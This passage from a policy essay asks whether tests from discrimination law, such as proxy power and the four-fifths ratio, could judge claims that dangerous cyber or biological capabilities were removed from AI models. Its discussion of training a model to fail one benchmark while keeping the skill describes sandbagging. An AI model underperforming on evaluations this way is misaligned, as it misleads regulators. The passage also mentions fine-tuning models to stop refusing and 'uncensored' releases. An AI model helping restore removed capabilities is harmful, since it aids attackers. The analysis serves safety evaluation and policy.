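Fagan compares models by their *total proxy power*, which is roughly the strength of each input's correlation with race, multiplied by how much that input contributes to the prediction, and added up over all the inputs. Suppose two lending models predict repayment equally well. One relies on credit score, income and age and has a proxy power of 0.08. The other relies on details such as the customer's type of phone and email address and has a proxy power of 0.05, so the bank should use the second model. Fagan also suggests that lawmakers could set a threshold,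 perhaps 5 percent, below which they would ignore differences and let a bank stop searching for a better model.

Fagan's shortcut for measuring proxy power is to add race to the finished model and see how much more of the variation in repayment it explains. If the share rises from 65 to 70 percent, the proxy power is 5 percent. The result can be badly wrong. In another of his examples, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts together predict default perfectly, but only because they reveal who is divorced. Adding marital status can't improve a perfect prediction, so the shortcut gives these inputs a proxy power of zero even though they are only proxies. Fagan does warn that the shortcut suits only some situations, and multiplying and adding would catch this error.

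Applied to AI, his approach would mean taking two models equally good at ordinary programming and choosing the one worse at writing exploits. Nobody would have to find the proxies inside either model. But it is hard to decide whether two models are equally good. Fagan says a comparison needs a clearly defined goal. For lenders, that goal is repayment, but Harvard had no such goal when it told the Supreme Court that its admissions policy was meant to "train future leaders". A general-purpose model has even less of a single goal, and its developer can choose tests of usefulness that favor whichever version it wants to release.

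### The four-fifths ratio

Under an older and simpler test in federal hiring guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). An employer that hires 50 percent of its male applicants and 35 percent of its female applicants has a ratio of 0.70, below the threshold of 0.80. A smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

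The table applies the same arithmetic to Anthropic's results, dividing Opus 5's score by Mythos 5's. A low ratio counts against an employer, but here it would count in the developer's favour only if withholding cyber practice caused the gap, which these figures can't show.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a flaw found | 79.4% | 80.0% | 0.99 |
| ExploitBench: average stages reached | 10.14 | 10.80 | 0.94 |
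| ExploitBench: full exploits | 99 | 132 | 0.75 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 33.7% | 47.0% | 0.72 |
| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 0.59 |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

By the four-fifths standard, Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but falls short at exploiting them. The result depends heavily on what is counted, since on ExploitBench Opus 5 passes for average progress but fails for complete exploits. The UK's AI Security Institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks, which fits the ratios at the top of the table better than those at the bottom. The lowest ratio comes from only 17 exploits, 13 by Mythos 5 and 4 by Opus 5. If the two models were equally skilled, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 20.

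A model with a low ratio can still be dangerous. Opus 5 wrote a working exploit in more than half of its Firefox trials, a rate that would be dangerous whatever another model scored. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reports that researchers used Opus 5 to exploit a flaw in a forum, which they combined with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on to reach the company's internal systems.

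The comparator also changes. Anthropic reports that its later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's ratio just by releasing a stronger model alongside it.

Nobody yet has the evidence to pick a cut-off for safety, because regulators would need to know how much real harm goes with each score. Swisher describes the 80 percent figure as a policy choice that nobody derived from first principles. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* found that it misses many real cases of discrimination and often flags fair practices. Employers and claimants can tolerate these errors because the ratio only helps to start an inquiry, and a court can look at other evidence. But a cut-off for AI might be the last check before a developer publishes a model's weights, which it can't take back.

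Another difference, noted by Raghavan and Kim (2026), is that courts use statistical tests to look back at a practice and decide whether it needs more scrutiny, while developers who adopt the same tests as fairness metrics use them as targets when building a model. A developer that had to bring the Firefox ratio below 0.8 could train its model to do badly on Firefox without reducing its skill with other browsers.

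The federal government is withdrawing the guidelines that contain the ratio. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they were inconsistent with the employment statute, and the Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its regulations on 31 July. The National Law Review reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its own interpretive version, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says the proposal went to the White House for review. These changes are part of the wider retreat from disparate impact and have no bearing on whether a ratio could be useful in AI.

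### Where the comparison is weak

Discrimination is usually a wrong in how someone *uses* information, while a model that could help with an attack is a risk even before anyone asks it for help. In Tschantz's terms, the law is mostly concerned with proxy use, and safety with capacity. This is the main reason the blindness and intent tests carry over so badly. The effects test carries over better, provided testers measure what the model can do when they try to elicit the capability, not only what it does in ordinary use.

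Another difference is that a lender's model finds proxies for race even when nobody wants it to, because training rewards accurate predictions. Someone who wants to misuse a model will change tactics after each failure and may retrain it. Discrimination law has dealt with determined opponents too, such as the Oklahoma legislators who replaced one racial proxy with another. If ordinary training rebuilds a missing ability by accident, an attacker can probably get it too, but an attacker might also get it when ordinary training doesn't rebuild it.

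Disparate impact tests compare average outcomes between groups, but a removal claim also depends on the worst case. One wrongly refused loan barely changes a bank's approval rates, whereas a single attack may be catastrophic. Suppose unlearning cuts the number of dangerous tasks a model can do from 60 to 6. Its average score falls by 90%, but if one of those six tasks is the step that novices can't manage alone, the removal has failed. The law also lets one person bring a disparate treatment claim, but that claim depends on intent. A safety reviewer can still compare people with and without the model, and report the best result any tester achieved alongside the average.

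Correlation also differs from derivation. A zip code reveals race only because of where people happen to live, and the link would vanish if they moved. The formula of a toxic molecule, however, always follows from high-school chemistry. Deriving it can give the exact answer, rather than the odds a correlation gives about a person, but how far anyone gets depends on skill. The calculations that show how weak proxies add up therefore can't predict how much a model will derive.

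The comparison holds better for facts that can't be derived from other knowledge. One example may be which of several plausible laboratory methods works. A model that wasn't trained on the answer can only guess it from whatever correlates with it, so filtering the answer out of the training data should have a lasting effect. If a model can derive the missing knowledge, a removal claim needs an expiry date, because the next model may be better at chemistry and so better able to derive it.

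The last difference works in the developer's favour. In security, making an attack harder is useful even if it remains possible, which is why people buy locks that a professional could pick. This reasoning rarely applies in civil rights law. A training algorithm finds a proxy without extra effort, and an applicant refused because of an obscure proxy is no better off than one refused because of an obvious one. Judging capability removal only by analogy with lending would therefore undervalue it. Restoring medical knowledge took about 13 times as much text after Rathi and Radford's token filter as after RMU. If a filter raised the cost of an attack from $1,000 to $13,000, it would stop many amateurs, but not the team that Wallace and colleagues imagined.

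Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks already includes how much human effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into an attack and how easily an attacker could obtain it. But requiring more effort protects people only as long as every attacker has to make that effort. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Once somebody restores a missing capability and shares the result, everyone else can use it without repeating the work.

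### A removal claim that someone could check

A good removal claim is one that an outsider could disprove. The developer has to identify what it removed and what it kept, and describe the attacker and the attacker's resources. It also has to compare the model with a search engine, to show how much danger the model adds, and with a copy that did learn the material, to show whether the removal made any difference. The developer can make this copy cheaply by training the filtered model on the missing material.

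A trial must be able to test the limit. Suppose 2 percent of people succeed at a task with only a search engine. To show with the usual 95 percent confidence that a model raises that rate by no more than one percentage point, a developer would need about 1,500 people in each group, even if the model had no effect. The invented claim below uses 200 people in each group and a limit of five points. A regulator might reasonably find that limit too loose for the most dangerous subjects, and would then have to require a larger trial or safeguards that don't depend on removal.

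> Before training Model A, we filtered out documents that explain any of the 40 laboratory techniques listed in Annex 1. Auditors searched the filtered data for 500 papers on those techniques and found two. We kept general virology because doctors and students need it. Twelve specialists then spent six months and $1 million of computing power trying to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the model to stop refusing, retrained it on published papers about the techniques, and gave it a web browser. Annex 2 reports their best result. We gave the most capable version they produced to 200 biology graduates who had never used the techniques. Each had 40 hours, with unlimited attempts, to complete the harmless planning task in Annex 3. Five succeeded, compared with four of 200 similar graduates who had only a search engine and 30 of 200 who used a copy of the model that had learned the material.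 We claim that Model A, even after such an attack, raises the chance that a graduate like these completes the task within 40 hours by less than five percentage points. Our estimate is half a point, and the 95 percent confidence interval extends to about four. We make no claim about specialists, about people with more time or with unpublished material, or about any technique that is not in Annex 1. This claim expires in six months. We will withdraw it sooner if anyone shows that retraining Model A, or combining it with a newer model, can raise such a graduate's chance by five points or more.
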